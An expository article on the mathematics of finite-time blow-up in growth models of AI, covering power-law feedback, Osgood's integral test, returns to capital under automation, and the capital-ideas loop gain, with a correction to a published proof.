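# Finite-time blow-up in growth models of AI with investment in compute, data and energy

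## Growth models and the condition for reaching infinity in finite time

A growth model is a set of equations that describes how a quantity, such as an economy's output or the capability of AI systems, changes over time. In most growth models, the quantity may rise for ever but is finite at every date. In a few, it grows past every finite value as a particular date approaches, and the solution cannot continue past that date. Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up. In the mathematics of growth, "singularity" means only this, though futurists also use the word for many other sorts of turning point.

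The subject is relevant to AI because AI can help pay for its own improvement. A company that sells AI services can spend the revenue on chips, data and electricity to train better systems, which bring in more revenue. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, model this loop with four resources (compute, data, energy and capital). These resources raise capability, and greater capability helps to increase the resources. Research can create a second loop. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out what kinds of growth could result.

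Whether growth of this sort can reach infinity in finite time depends on how strongly the speed of improvement responds to the level already reached. Few people who use these models expect an actual infinity. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, say that basic physics rules it out and treat the infinite path as a benchmark that a real economy might resemble for some time.

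### Production functions and accumulable inputs

A production function relates output to inputs. In the simplest version, Y = F(K, L), output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings, chips, power stations) and labour L. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output. They also assume that each extra unit of capital adds less output than the last when labour stays the same.

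An elasticity measures how much an input matters at the margin: it is the percentage change in output when that input rises by 1%. Elasticities are easiest to read in the Cobb–Douglas production function, named after the two men who tested it against data in the 1920s:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Here A is the level of technology, and the exponents are the elasticities. Under competition, each exponent also equals the share of income that goes to the owners of that input. Capital's share in developed countries has long been about one third, so α = 1/3 is a common choice. With that value, 1% more capital yields about a third of 1% more output, and doubling the capital stock raises output by only 26%.

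Capital and labour differ in a way that matters for everything that follows. A firm can turn output into more machines, but it cannot turn output into more adults of working age. An input that grows when people invest output in it is an accumulable input. Capital follows the rule

dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, and δ is the rate of depreciation, the fraction of the capital stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Take an economy with capital of 300, output of 100 a year, a saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5%. It adds 20 units of capital in a year, loses 15 and ends with 305.

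Growth models differ in the rule they use for technology. An exogenous growth model takes a steady rate of technical progress as given. In an endogenous growth model, people produce technology deliberately, using researchers, equipment and the stock of existing ideas. This choice determines which feedback loops the model contains. Output in an exogenous model can be invested in machines but cannot speed up technical progress, whereas in an endogenous model it can. AI that does research would strengthen this link between output and technical progress.

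### How easily one input replaces another

If labour cannot accumulate, we need to know how much a shortage of it holds back output. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another, buyers use ε% more of it relative to the other. A high ε means that the two inputs replace each other easily. When ε is zero, they work only in fixed proportions, as in Trammell and Korinek's example of bicycle frames and wheels, where a third wheel is no use without a second frame.

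The standard formula for two inputs keeps ε the same at all quantities, hence its name, constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later and more technical version of their review, write it with a weight on each input. Leaving out their technology terms, it is

Y = [w·K^ρ + (1−w)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε−1)/ε

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. ρ is negative when ε is below 1 and positive when ε is above 1. As ε approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb–Douglas form, with w as the exponent on capital.

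The following calculation shows how much output growth depends on ε. Both inputs have a weight of one half, labour stays at 1 and capital grows from 1 to 10,000. Output starts at 1 for every value of ε.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with capital of 100 | Output with capital of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| ε = 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 | 100 |
| ε = 2 | 30 | 2,550 |
| Perfect substitutes | 50.5 | 5,000.5 |

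When ε is 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however much capital the economy accumulates, because labour limits production. When ε is 1, output has no upper limit, but each additional unit of capital adds less to it. When ε is above 1, capital can sustain growth almost by itself.

Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity between capital and labour at no more than 1 today, citing a review of the empirical estimates. The same formula applies to tasks within an economy. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity between tasks well below 1, which makes growth accelerate only slowly even as machines take over most tasks. AI could either raise ε, by allowing machines to do what only people could do before, or leave ε low and increase the amount of whatever is scarce.

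### The power-law equation and its blow-up time

Put the Cobb–Douglas function into the capital equation, hold labour and technology fixed and ignore depreciation. The result is dK/dt = (a constant)·K^α: capital grows at a speed that is a power of the capital already there. Many richer models reduce to the same form after some algebra, with an exponent that combines several parameters. It is worth studying by itself. Let x be the quantity that grows, with time in years:

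dx/dt = a·x^p

In the equation dx/dt = a·x^p, the coefficient a scales the growth rate and the exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by x gives the proportional growth rate, a·x^(p−1), which falls as x grows if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1 and rises if p is above 1.

If x starts at 1 and a = 0.1 a year, growth begins at 10% a year for any p. With p = 0, x grows linearly by 0.1 a year, so the first doubling takes 10 years and the second takes 20. With p between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential; for example, p = 1/2 makes x grow like the square of time. With p = 1, growth is exponential, and each doubling takes 6.9 years for as long as the equation holds.

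Above p = 1 the feedback is superlinear, meaning that doubling x more than doubles its speed. The growth is now hyperbolic, and the time it takes to reach infinity follows in a few lines. Move everything that contains x to one side:

x^(−p) dx = a dt

Integrate both sides from the start, where x = x₀ and t = 0:

[x₀^(1−p) − x^(1−p)] / (p−1) = a·t

As x grows without limit, x^(1−p) shrinks to zero, because its exponent is negative. What remains is a finite time:

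T = x₀^(1−p) / (a(p−1))

The last step fails when p ≤ 1. In that case x^(1−p) does not shrink as x grows (at p = 1, a logarithm replaces it), so x does not reach infinity in finite time.

With a = 0.1 and x₀ = 1, the formula becomes T = 10/(p−1). The same integral taken from x to 2x gives the doubling time, and each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

| p | Blow-up time | First doubling | Each doubling compared with the one before |
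|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 6.9 years | 100% |
| 1.01 | 1,000 years | 6.9 years | 99% |
| 1.2 | 50 years | 6.5 years | 87% |
| 1.5 | 20 years | 5.9 years | 71% |
| 2 | 10 years | 5 years | 50% |

In the row for p = 1.2, x doubles infinitely many times in 50 years. The first doubling takes 6.47 years, the second 5.63 and the third 4.91, each about 87% as long as the last. These times form a geometric series that sums to 6.47/(1−0.8706), or 50 years. After 37.5 years x has doubled ten times and stands at about 1,000. It passes a million shortly before year 47 and a billion shortly after year 49.

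Blow-up takes much longer when p is only slightly above 1. The blow-up time is 1/((p−1)g), where g is the initial growth rate. An economy that initially grows at 3% a year reaches infinity in about 167 years if p = 1.2, but takes more than 3,300 years if p = 1.01. Over shorter periods, the distinction between explosive and ordinary growth is mathematically correct but can have little practical use. For example, if x starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year with p = 1.01, it reaches about 37,600 after a century, compared with 22,000 under exponential growth, and blow-up is still nine centuries away.

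If p is above 1, blow-up occurs for any positive value of the coefficient a, and doubling a halves the blow-up time. No value of a produces blow-up when p is 1 or below.

Growth also does not have to follow the power law exactly. Jafari and colleagues state that if the speed of improvement is always at least a·x^p, with p above 1, blow-up comes no later than T. To see why, compare x with a quantity that starts at the same value and grows at exactly the power-law speed. At every level x grows at least as fast, so it never falls behind and must also reach infinity by T. By the same reasoning, if the speed never exceeds a·x, with a fixed, x never rises above an exponential curve and is finite at every date.

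The same equation is also used outside economics. Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa (2010), in *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations with noise*, apply it to fatigue cracks, which grow faster as they get longer, at a speed that engineers describe with a power law. In their example, a crack in an aeroplane wing, the engineer wants to know when the crack will have crossed the wing. Engineers can estimate this well enough with an equation that blows up, even though no crack becomes infinitely long, because the crossing comes before the blow-up date.

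### The general test

A power law is convenient, but AI progress and economic growth may not follow one. We therefore also ask what happens under the general rule dx/dt = f(x), where the speed can be any function of the level x.

The answer goes back to the mathematician William Osgood, whose paper of 1898 Ceballos-Lira and colleagues cite as the origin of the test. To climb a small step dx at speed f(x) takes a time of dx/f(x). Adding up the steps from the starting level to infinity gives the total time:

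T = ∫ dx/f(x), from x₀ to ∞

x blows up at time T if the integral is finite, and stays finite at every date if the integral is infinite. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, states the condition in this form for any f that is reasonably smooth and positive at every level from x₀ upwards. When f(x) = a·x^p, the integral gives the earlier formula, and it is finite for p above 1 and infinite otherwise.

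Blow-up also requires f to stay positive from the starting point upward. If f falls to zero at some higher level, x can never pass that level, whatever f does above it. If f is negative at the start, x shrinks. Depreciation can make f negative. Take f(x) = 0.1·x^1.2 − 0.12·x, a superlinear gain less a loss of 12% a year. At x = 1 the loss exceeds the gain, so x declines towards zero even though p is 1.2. Gain and loss balance at about x = 2.5, and x blows up only if it starts above that level.

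So long as f is positive, whether the process reaches infinity in finite time depends on how f behaves at very high levels of x. A stretch of slow growth only adds a delay. If progress between x = 10 and x = 11 dropped to a hundredth of a unit a year, crossing that stretch would take a century, but the process would still reach infinity in finite time if the rest of the integral was finite. Ord concludes that no local property of f determines whether blow-up occurs. In particular, it is neither necessary nor sufficient for f to bend upwards everywhere.

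Ceballos-Lira and colleagues extend the test to growth whose rate also varies with time, dx/dt = a(t)·f(x). The integral of 1/f(x) from x₀ to infinity is the total that a(t) must accumulate for x to reach infinity, so blow-up occurs only if the integral of a(t) over all future time exceeds it.

An exponent of 1.2 guarantees blow-up only if nothing else in the process declines over time. In the earlier example with p = 1.2 and x₀ = 1, reaching infinity requires a total of 5, which a constant pace of 0.1 a year supplies in 50 years. If the pace instead decays by 1% a year, perhaps because useful ideas run out for reasons unconnected with x, the total supply over all time is 0.1/0.01 = 10. That is still enough, but blow-up moves from year 50 to about year 69. If the pace decays by 2% a year, the total supply approaches 5 but never reaches it, so x stays finite forever.

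### Growth that outruns every exponential and never blows up

In the power-law equation there are only two possibilities above exponential growth and below it: either p is at most 1, and growth is exponential or slower, or p is above 1, and the quantity blows up. It is tempting to conclude that anything faster than exponential must reach infinity at some date. Ord shows with a simple counterexample that this is wrong:

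dx/dt = x·log x

Growth is superexponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential curve, which requires the proportional growth rate, f(x)/x, to rise without limit. When f(x) = x·log x, this rate is log x, which rises without limit, though slowly, so growth is superexponential. But the time taken to reach x is the integral of 1/(x·log x), which is log(log x) plus a constant. This also increases without limit as x does, so x does not reach infinity in finite time.

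The solution is easy to find. Write u for log x. Then du/dt = u, so u grows exponentially, and x, which is e raised to the power u, grows as an exponential of an exponential:

x(t) = x₀^(e^t)

The starting level must be above 1 because f must be positive, and log x is zero at 1 and negative below it.

We can see how fast this is by comparing three processes that start at x = e (about 2.72) and initially grow at 10% a year. One grows exponentially, one follows the power law with p = 1.2, and one follows x·log x with a coefficient of 0.1.

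| Year | Exponential | Power law, p = 1.2 | x·log x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 35 | 1,618 |
| 40 | 148 | 8,500 | about 10^24 |
| 49 | 365 | about 10^9 | about 10^58 |
| 50 | 403 | infinite | about 10^64 |
| 60 | 1,097 | no value | about 10^175 |

The power law blows up after fifty years, but the process in the last column, which never blows up, stays ahead of it until less than a thousandth of a second before the end. Whether a process blows up is therefore separate from how fast it grows. For someone worried about how much AI could change within a decade, the process in the last column is a greater concern than the power law.

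There is a series of such cases between exponential growth and blow-up. Ord notes that x·log x·log(log x) yields a triple exponential, that a further logarithm yields a quadruple one, and that none of them blows up. But a slightly stronger f does produce blow-up. If f(x) = 0.1·x·(log x)² and x starts at e, the integral is finite and x reaches infinity after 10 years.

Trammell and Korinek make the same distinction, using "Type I growth explosion" for a growth rate that rises without bound over time and "Type II growth explosion" for output that becomes infinite at a finite date. A rising growth rate alone does not show that a Type II explosion is occurring. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If that pattern continued forever, growth would be superexponential, but the measure would remain finite at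 every date.

No member of the power-law family falls in this middle zone. Ord thinks that x·log x could arise when the two factors have separate origins. For example, x could be the number of AI researchers, with each contributing in proportion to log x because researchers learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured the same form in 2003, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that the zone is narrow if improvement is continuous, and that a process would leave it if ideas became even slightly harder to find. He argues that the zone is much wider if improvement comes in discrete steps that each take time.

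A more ordinary model also falls in the zone, without needing a logarithm. Suppose machines can do all the work, so that output is proportional to capital, and suppose that machine productivity rises at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. Trammell and Korinek show that the growth rate of output then grows exponentially, which makes output growth double-exponential. An economy that begins at 5% a year, with machine productivity improving by 2% a year, grows at about 10% after 35 years and 20% after 70. Under the extended test, output never becomes infinite, because with p = 1 reaching infinity requires an unlimited total push, and a pace that rises exponentially supplies only a finite amount by any given date. Production can therefore be fully automated and growth can accelerate forever without blowing up. If output or AI also speeds up technical progress, machine productivity depends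 on x as well as on time, and the effective exponent can rise above 1.

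## Capital on its own: diminishing, constant and increasing returns

The smallest loop that could produce blow-up has a single accumulable input. People invest part of output in capital, the extra capital raises output, and they invest part of that too. If ideas stay fixed, the loop reduces to one equation:

dK/dt = r·K^ζ − δ·K

The coefficient r combines the saving rate, the state of technology and the size of the workforce, and δ is the rate of depreciation. The exponent ζ (zeta) measures returns to capital. Dividing by K gives the growth rate, r·K^(ζ−1) − δ. Depreciation removes the same fraction of capital at every level, so the outcome depends on how investment per unit of capital, r·K^(ζ−1), changes as K grows.

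### A threshold in the exponent and a threshold in the starting level

If ζ is below 1, investment per unit of capital falls as capital accumulates, until it only replaces what wears out. Capital settles at a steady state:

K* = (r/δ)^(1/(1−ζ))

If ζ equals 1, the growth rate is r − δ at every level of capital, and capital grows exponentially as long as r exceeds δ. If ζ is above 1, investment per unit of capital rises with K, so if capital is growing at all, its growth rate keeps rising and it reaches infinity at a finite date.

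The following table shows capital for five values of ζ. In every row, K starts at 1, r = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, so capital initially grows at 10% a year.

| ζ | Capital in year 10 | Capital in year 50 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | levels off at 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 28 | levels off at 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | grows at 10% a year for ever |
| 1.1 | 3.0 | 35,000 | infinite in year 69 |
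| 1.5 | 8.1 | no value | infinite in year 14 |

After ten years the values in the rows for 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are still close, although the economy with 0.9 will stagnate and the one with 1.1 will blow up.

An exponent above 1 is not sufficient for blow-up. Investment must also exceed depreciation at the start, which requires

K₀ > (δ/r)^(1/(ζ−1))

Below this level capital shrinks towards zero. With r = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 1.5, the threshold is 0.25. If r is 0.08, the threshold rises to 1.56, and an economy that starts with capital of 1 shrinks despite increasing returns. With r = 0.08 and ζ = 1.1 the threshold is 9.3, because weakly increasing returns outweigh depreciation only at a much larger capital stock.

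These levels depend on the units in which we measure capital, but starting above the threshold means that the capital stock is already growing. If it is, only the exponent determines whether the economy blows up in this equation.

A substitution gives the blow-up date. Let v = K^(1−ζ), which falls to zero as K goes to infinity. Differentiating v and inserting the capital equation produces a linear equation:

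dv/dt = (ζ−1)(δ·v − r)

Its solution is

v(t) = r/δ − (r/δ − v₀)·e^(δ(ζ−1)t)

Setting v to zero and solving for the time gives

T = −ln(1 − δ·K₀^(1−ζ)/r) / (δ(ζ−1))

With r = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and K₀ = 1, the numerator is −ln(0.5), or 0.693. For ζ = 1.1 the denominator is 0.01, so T is about 69 years. For ζ = 1.5 it is 0.05, so T is about 14 years. Blow-up takes much longer when K₀ is only just above the threshold. With ζ = 1.5 the threshold is 0.25, and blow-up from K₀ = 0.26 takes 79 years.

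Without depreciation, the two blow-up times would be 50 and 10 years, so depreciation delays blow-up by about 39% in this example. However, an economy without depreciation that also starts at 10% growth would take 100 years to blow up at ζ = 1.1. Net growth accelerates faster in the economy with depreciation because its gross investment starts at 20% of capital and rises, while the loss stays at 10%.

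### Why a fixed workforce keeps returns below 1

In the Cobb–Douglas function with a fixed workforce, ζ equals α, the exponent on capital, which is about one third. Each additional machine adds less output than the one before because the number of people who can operate the machines stays the same.

Increasing returns to scale do not change this by themselves. The economist Robert Solow, whose growth model of the 1950s has diminishing returns to capital, points out in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994) that an economy can have increasing returns to scale and still behave exactly as his model predicts. Suppose output is K^0.6·L^0.6. Doubling both inputs raises output by 130%, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 52%, so growth from capital alone still runs out.

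The exponent also determines the effect of extra saving. Suppose the economy in the table doubles its saving rate, which doubles r. With ζ = 1/3, output eventually settles 41% higher than it otherwise would, and growth then stops again. With ζ = 1, growth rises permanently from 10% to 30% a year. With ζ = 1.1, blow-up comes after 29 years instead of 69. Solow considered the result for ζ = 1 too good to be true, because if a country could permanently raise its growth rate just by investing more, it would be hard to explain why so few poor countries had done so.

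### Solow's objection to increasing returns

In the 1980s, economists began to build models with constant returns to capital, often by widening "capital" to include skills or knowledge. These models could produce permanent growth without technical progress from outside the model. Robert Lucas, one of their inventors, noted that slightly diminishing returns would remove this property. Solow added that slightly increasing returns would also destroy the model, because output would become infinite.

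In his example, output is K^1.05, so 20% more capital yields a little over 21% more output, a departure from constant returns that Solow thought might be too small to detect in data. Net investment is 10% of output, and capital is worth one year's output. Because net investment already allows for depreciation, the blow-up time is

T = (K₀/Y₀) / (s·h)

where s is the share of output that goes to net investment and h is the excess of the exponent over 1. This gives 1/(0.1 × 0.05), or 200 years. Solow remarked that a country like Germany or France would then reach infinite output in about two centuries, and he took this as a reason to reject the assumption.

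The blow-up date depends heavily on the capital–output ratio. If capital is worth three years' output, blow-up takes 600 years. A later date does not make the assumption plausible, however, because with Solow's other numbers, postponing blow-up for a million years would require an exponent of 1.00001, which no data could distinguish from 1. Solow concluded that these models need exactly constant returns, and that one would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect them.

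Exactly constant returns are therefore as special a case as Solow says, but his own model also needs an exponent to equal exactly 1. Growiec (2010) argues that every model capable of exponential growth has some knife-edge requirement of this kind. In Solow's model, the exponent is the one on A in the equation for technology, dA/dt = g·A. If it were 1.05 and g were 2% a year, technology starting at 1 would become infinite after 1,000 years. If it were 0.95, the growth rate of technology would fall towards zero. The need for an exact value is therefore a poor reason to choose Solow's model over one with constant returns to capital. Evidence about capital is a better reason to choose it. Solow judged that the cross-country studies of his time pointed towards diminishing returns, and capital's share of income is far below 1.

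The knife-edge argument also does not apply to a model in which ζ is, say, 1.5, because such a model does not depend on an exact value of ζ. The only objection to it is that infinite output is absurd. This is a good reason to think that the assumption must fail at some level of capital, but it does not establish which level, and growth could accelerate for a long time before capital reaches it.

### Machines that replace workers

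Solow said that he would reconsider if the evidence strongly supported constant returns to capital, and that economists would then need a convincing reason why returns had to be constant. Full automation would be such a reason. If machines do all the work and production needs nothing else, capital is the only input, so constant returns to scale become constant returns to capital. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and ζ equals 1 without any coincidence.

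Trammell and Korinek write the case of perfect substitution as Y = A·K + B·L, where A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. As machines accumulate, labour's share of income falls to zero and the growth rate of capital approaches s·A − δ. Output can then grow exponentially even without technological progress.

How fast capital grows depends on how quickly a machine can produce output worth its own cost. With a saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5%, capital grows by 15% a year if this takes one year, 5% if it takes two and 1.7% if it takes three. Full automation would remove the ceiling on growth, but growth would be rapid only if machines were productive enough. If A also rises at a steady rate, growth becomes double-exponential. Trammell and Korinek show that people would not normally cut their saving enough to stop the acceleration.

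Consumption might keep growing even if machines don't replace workers everywhere. In another of Trammell and Korinek's cases, machines build machines without human help, but consumer goods still require both machines and labour, combined in a Cobb–Douglas function. If the exponent on capital is one third and the machine stock grows by 15% a year, consumption grows by 5% a year, and labour keeps two thirds of the income from consumer goods. They put little weight on this case because it relies on an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If the elasticity were below 1, the supply of labour would limit consumption however many machines there were.

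The exponent can also change as an economy grows richer. Trammell and Korinek consider robots that can do any job but are at first too expensive to be worth building. Capital accumulation and technical progress raise wages, and firms start to build robots once

K/L > α / ((1−α)·θ)

where θ is the number of workers that one unit of capital can replace. When α is one third, this happens when capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot that replaces one worker. If such a robot costs $1 million, automation begins at $500,000 of capital per worker. Returns to capital diminish below that level and are constant above it. A low exponent in today's data is therefore weak evidence about returns in an automated economy.

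Land and natural resources lower the exponent on capital, ζ, again. If machines replace all workers but production also needs a fixed input, which Trammell and Korinek call land, with an exponent of 0.05, then ζ is 0.95. They chose a small exponent for land because natural resources now receive less than 5% of income. In the long run, output grows at the rate of technical progress divided by 1 − ζ. If technology improves by 1% a year, long-run growth is 1.5% a year with the usual ζ of one third and 20% with a ζ of 0.95.

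Trammell and Korinek call the difference between this outcome and superexponential growth a technicality when land's share is small. But the long run may be far away. For example, suppose an economy grows at 5% a year just after automation, with 5% depreciation and technology improving by 1% a year. It needs about 65 years to reach 10% growth if land's share is 5%, compared with 41 years if production needs no land.

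Slightly diminishing returns are also a common argument against forecasts of explosive growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that diminishing returns eventually set in if the exponent on capital is even a little below 1. This is correct, but it can happen very late. With r = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.95, capital levels off only after growing about a million-fold. A fixed input that machines cannot replace at all, perhaps energy, would be a much stronger constraint than its small exponent suggests.

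### Automating production compared with automating research

Automating production speeds up growth under almost all the assumptions Trammell and Korinek consider. The effect of automating only research is less certain. If people still do all the production work, more machines add little to output directly, and growth depends on better technology. Better technology raises output, which pays for more research machines, but new ideas become harder to find.

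The outcome depends on λ, the returns to research effort, and on a second exponent, β. When technology is 1% more advanced, the same research effort makes it grow β% more slowly. Research by machines can sustain exponential growth with a constant population if λ equals β, and it leads to blow-up if λ is larger. Both outcomes require λ/β to be at least 1, but Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third. With that estimate and a population growing by 1% a year, automating research raises the long-run growth of technology only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

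There could still be a burst of growth first as capital moves into research, and that research could allow production to be automated sooner. Trammell and Korinek also give reasons why the ratio may be higher when machines do the research. For instance, a large integrated AI system may lose less to duplication than a large group of separate people. If machines take over both production and research, their standard model of research leads to blow-up if capital has any positive effect on research, because better ideas then raise an exponent that is already 1.

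### Constant returns up to a capacity limit

In the models of full automation, machines can replace workers without limit. *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) assumes instead that AI can replace them only up to some capacity. Data, compute or organisations' ability to use AI might set this limit. In its model, firms can use capital as ordinary equipment or as AI that does people's work. Each unit of AI capital supplies γ units of labour.

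While capital is scarce, firms buy only equipment, and each extra unit of capital returns less than the last. Once AI becomes worthwhile, firms divide new capital between equipment and AI. The two then grow together, so the amount of labour per piece of equipment stays the same, and the return on extra capital is constant. After AI reaches its capacity, only equipment can grow, and the return falls again.

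Caballero's January 2026 version, *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, derives where the flat stretch begins and ends. With the human workforce set to 1, the stretch begins when capital reaches α/((1−α)γ), which is also Trammell and Korinek's condition for building robots. It ends at a level of capital that rises in proportion to AI capacity.

Suppose that α is one third, that a unit of AI capital does as much work as the whole human workforce, and that the capacity limit is 10 units. The return is then constant from K = 0.5 to K = 15.5. Capital grows 31-fold over this range, which would have cut the return by 90% without AI. If capital then doubles, the return falls by 59%, because all the new capital goes into equipment. Data from the range with constant returns would show no sign of the limit. Blow-up is impossible in this economy because it depends on how the equation behaves at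 very high levels of capital, where returns diminish.

Caballero asks whether investors would finance growth to a high level of capital. In his model, workers spend all their wages, while the owners of capital save a larger share as they get richer. AI shifts income towards the owners, which increases saving and eventually lowers the return that investors require. The model can therefore have two stable steady states, one with little capital and no AI, and one with much more capital and AI at full capacity. An unstable steady state lies between them. It is somewhat like the threshold in the starting level when ζ exceeds 1, but an economy above it approaches a finite level of capital.

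Expectations also matter in this model. If investors become optimistic, the market value of capital rises above its replacement cost, firms invest, and the economy can move towards the high steady state. If investors lose confidence on the way, valuations fall, investment collapses and capital shrinks back to the low steady state, even though the technology has not changed. Reaching the high steady state also requires that the cost of adjusting the capital stock be neither too low nor too high. Caballero describes his case as a possibility argument and does not claim that current AI valuations fit the model. Faster obsolescence, a real concern for computer chips, could remove the high steady state altogether.

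### When automation can pay for itself

Workers' saving plays no part in Caballero's model, but in practice it could help finance automation, which may reduce wages. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation can continue without that saving. They distinguish ordinary capital from "artificial labour", machines that do people's work but can be accumulated like capital. "Breakaway" occurs when saving from the income of capital and artificial labour covers the investment needed to maintain the machines and keep automating tasks.

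For example, let output be 100, of which capital earns one third and human and artificial labour share the rest. The owners of machines receive the income of both capital and artificial labour and save 30% of it, and continued automation costs 18. If artificial labour earns a quarter of all labour income, the owners save 15 and still need 3 from workers. If its share rises to a half, they save 20, which covers the whole cost. Their savings would still cover it if output fell to 95, because they would save 19. Edhan and Hellman show more generally that automating more tasks can bring breakaway closer while reducing output, if it shifts enough income to the owners of machines.

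Breakaway can occur with only partial automation, and it may not last. In Edhan and Hellman's basic case, the cost of automating further tasks at a constant pace is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still do. Raising the automated share from 50% to 90% therefore makes this part of the cost five times as high. Unless the required pace slows, the owners of machines must increase their saving enough to cover the rise.

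In the single-capital equation, breakaway resembles the condition that machine owners' saving alone funds enough investment to exceed depreciation. It does not imply increasing returns, because in Edhan and Hellman's production function, doubling both capital and artificial labour at most doubles output if the technology that makes human workers more productive stays the same. An economy could therefore finance all its automation from the income of its machines and still grow no faster than exponentially.

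## Capital and ideas together: when the loop amplifies itself

An economy can grow faster than exponentially if some of its capital does research. Better ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more capital, and the extra capital produces ideas faster. Even though capital and research may each have diminishing returns alone, together they can still make output reach infinity in finite time.

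Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a book chapter from 2019, describe this loop with a production function and two equations for growth:

Y = A^σ·K^α·L^(1−α)

dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K

dA/dt = K^β·S^λ·A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, and S is the research effort of people. Both S and the workforce L stay constant, so only capital and ideas can grow. The exponents α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure how much capital contributes to production and to research. The exponent φ is the effect of past ideas on new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier and negative if they make them harder, and the model requires it to be below 1. (In Trammell and Korinek's research equation, β stood for what is 1−φ here.)

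The remaining exponent, σ, is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas rises by 1%. Its value depends on how we measure that stock. If we measure ideas by their effect on output, σ equals 1, and φ changes so that the ratio σ/(1−φ) stays the same. Only this ratio affects the threshold, so most of the examples below use σ = 1.

### Deriving the loop gain

The difficulty with these equations is that each quantity affects its own growth as well as that of the other. A change of variables removes this. Let k = K^(1−α). Differentiating gives

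dk/dt = (1−α)·K^(−α)·dK/dt

The factor K^(−α) cancels the K^α in output. The same step with a = A^(1−φ) cancels the A^φ in the research equation. Leaving out depreciation for the moment, and collecting the constants in c₁ and c₂, we get

dk/dt = c₁·a^n, with n = σ/(1−φ)

da/dt = c₂·k^m, with m = β/(1−α)

Now k grows at a speed that depends only on a, and a grows at a speed that depends only on k. Dividing one equation by the other gives c₁·a^n da = c₂·k^m dk. After integration, a^(n+1) is proportional to k^(m+1), apart from a constant that stops mattering at high levels. Using this to replace k in the second equation leaves a single power law:

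da/dt = C·a^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

As with any power law, a reaches infinity in finite time if η is above 1. This requires m(n+1) > m+1, which simplifies to mn > 1. The product mn is the loop gain:

γ = σβ / ((1−α)(1−φ))

If γ is above 1, capital and ideas both blow up. If γ equals 1, they grow exponentially in the long run. If γ is below 1, they grow like a power of time, and their growth rates fall towards zero unless something outside the loop, such as population, keeps growing.

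The loop gain is the product of two responses. The first, σ/(1−α), is the response of capital to ideas. If α is one third and σ is 1, ideas that are 1% better raise output by 1% and eventually capital by 1% too. That capital raises output by another third of a percent, which funds more capital, and so on, until capital is 1.5% higher. The second, β/(1−φ), is the response of ideas to capital. If β is one third and φ is −2, 1% more capital speeds up research by a third of a percent, but the stock of ideas ends up only 0.11% higher because each advance makes the next one harder. The loop gain is 1.5 × 0.11, or about 0.17, so a 1% improvement in ideas leads to a further improvement of about 0.17% after one trip round the loop.

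Aghion and colleagues give an example in which α, β and φ are all one half, so γ equals 2σ. Blow-up then occurs if σ exceeds one half, even though capital has diminishing returns in both production and research. With σ = 1, γ is 2 and η is 1.5. If ideas initially grow by 2% a year and capital by 3%, the ratio this economy tends towards, output starts out growing by 3.5% a year and becomes infinite after 200 years.

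Depreciation does not change the threshold. In the equation with capital alone, an economy that started with too little capital shrank towards zero despite increasing returns. That can't happen here because ideas do not depreciate. However low capital falls, research continues, A keeps rising, and investment eventually exceeds depreciation. If ideas also became obsolete at a steady rate, the economy would again need to start above a minimum level.

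### The error in the published proof and ChatGPT's replacement

Aghion and colleagues published the correct condition with a faulty proof. They multiplied the growth rates of capital and ideas and tried to show that the growth rate of the faster-growing variable must rise at least as fast as a certain positive power of that variable's level. The last step does not follow. In the example with γ = 2, capital grows faster than ideas, and the argument implies that capital's growth rate rises at least as fast as K^(1/2). Solving the equations shows that it rises only like K^(1/6), which is still enough for blow-up.

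Philip Trammell found the error while reviewing the chapter and supplied a correct proof. His review appears in The Unjournal's public evaluations, which are also titled *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. He reported five new mistakes in all. None overturned the main conclusions, but he warned that such mistakes make it harder to trust results one has not checked. The three economists replied in February 2023 that they agreed with both reviewers' points, and Charles Jones marked the faulty step on his online copy.

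Jones suspected that there was a simpler proof than Trammell's and used the problem to test AI models. In December 2025, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced the change of variables shown above, and in January 2026 Jones posted its answer in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026). He wrote that he wished he had thought of it in 2017. ChatGPT's derivation differentiates the equation for *a* again instead of dividing the two equations, but it reaches the same exponent η. Its treatment of depreciation is only a sketch.

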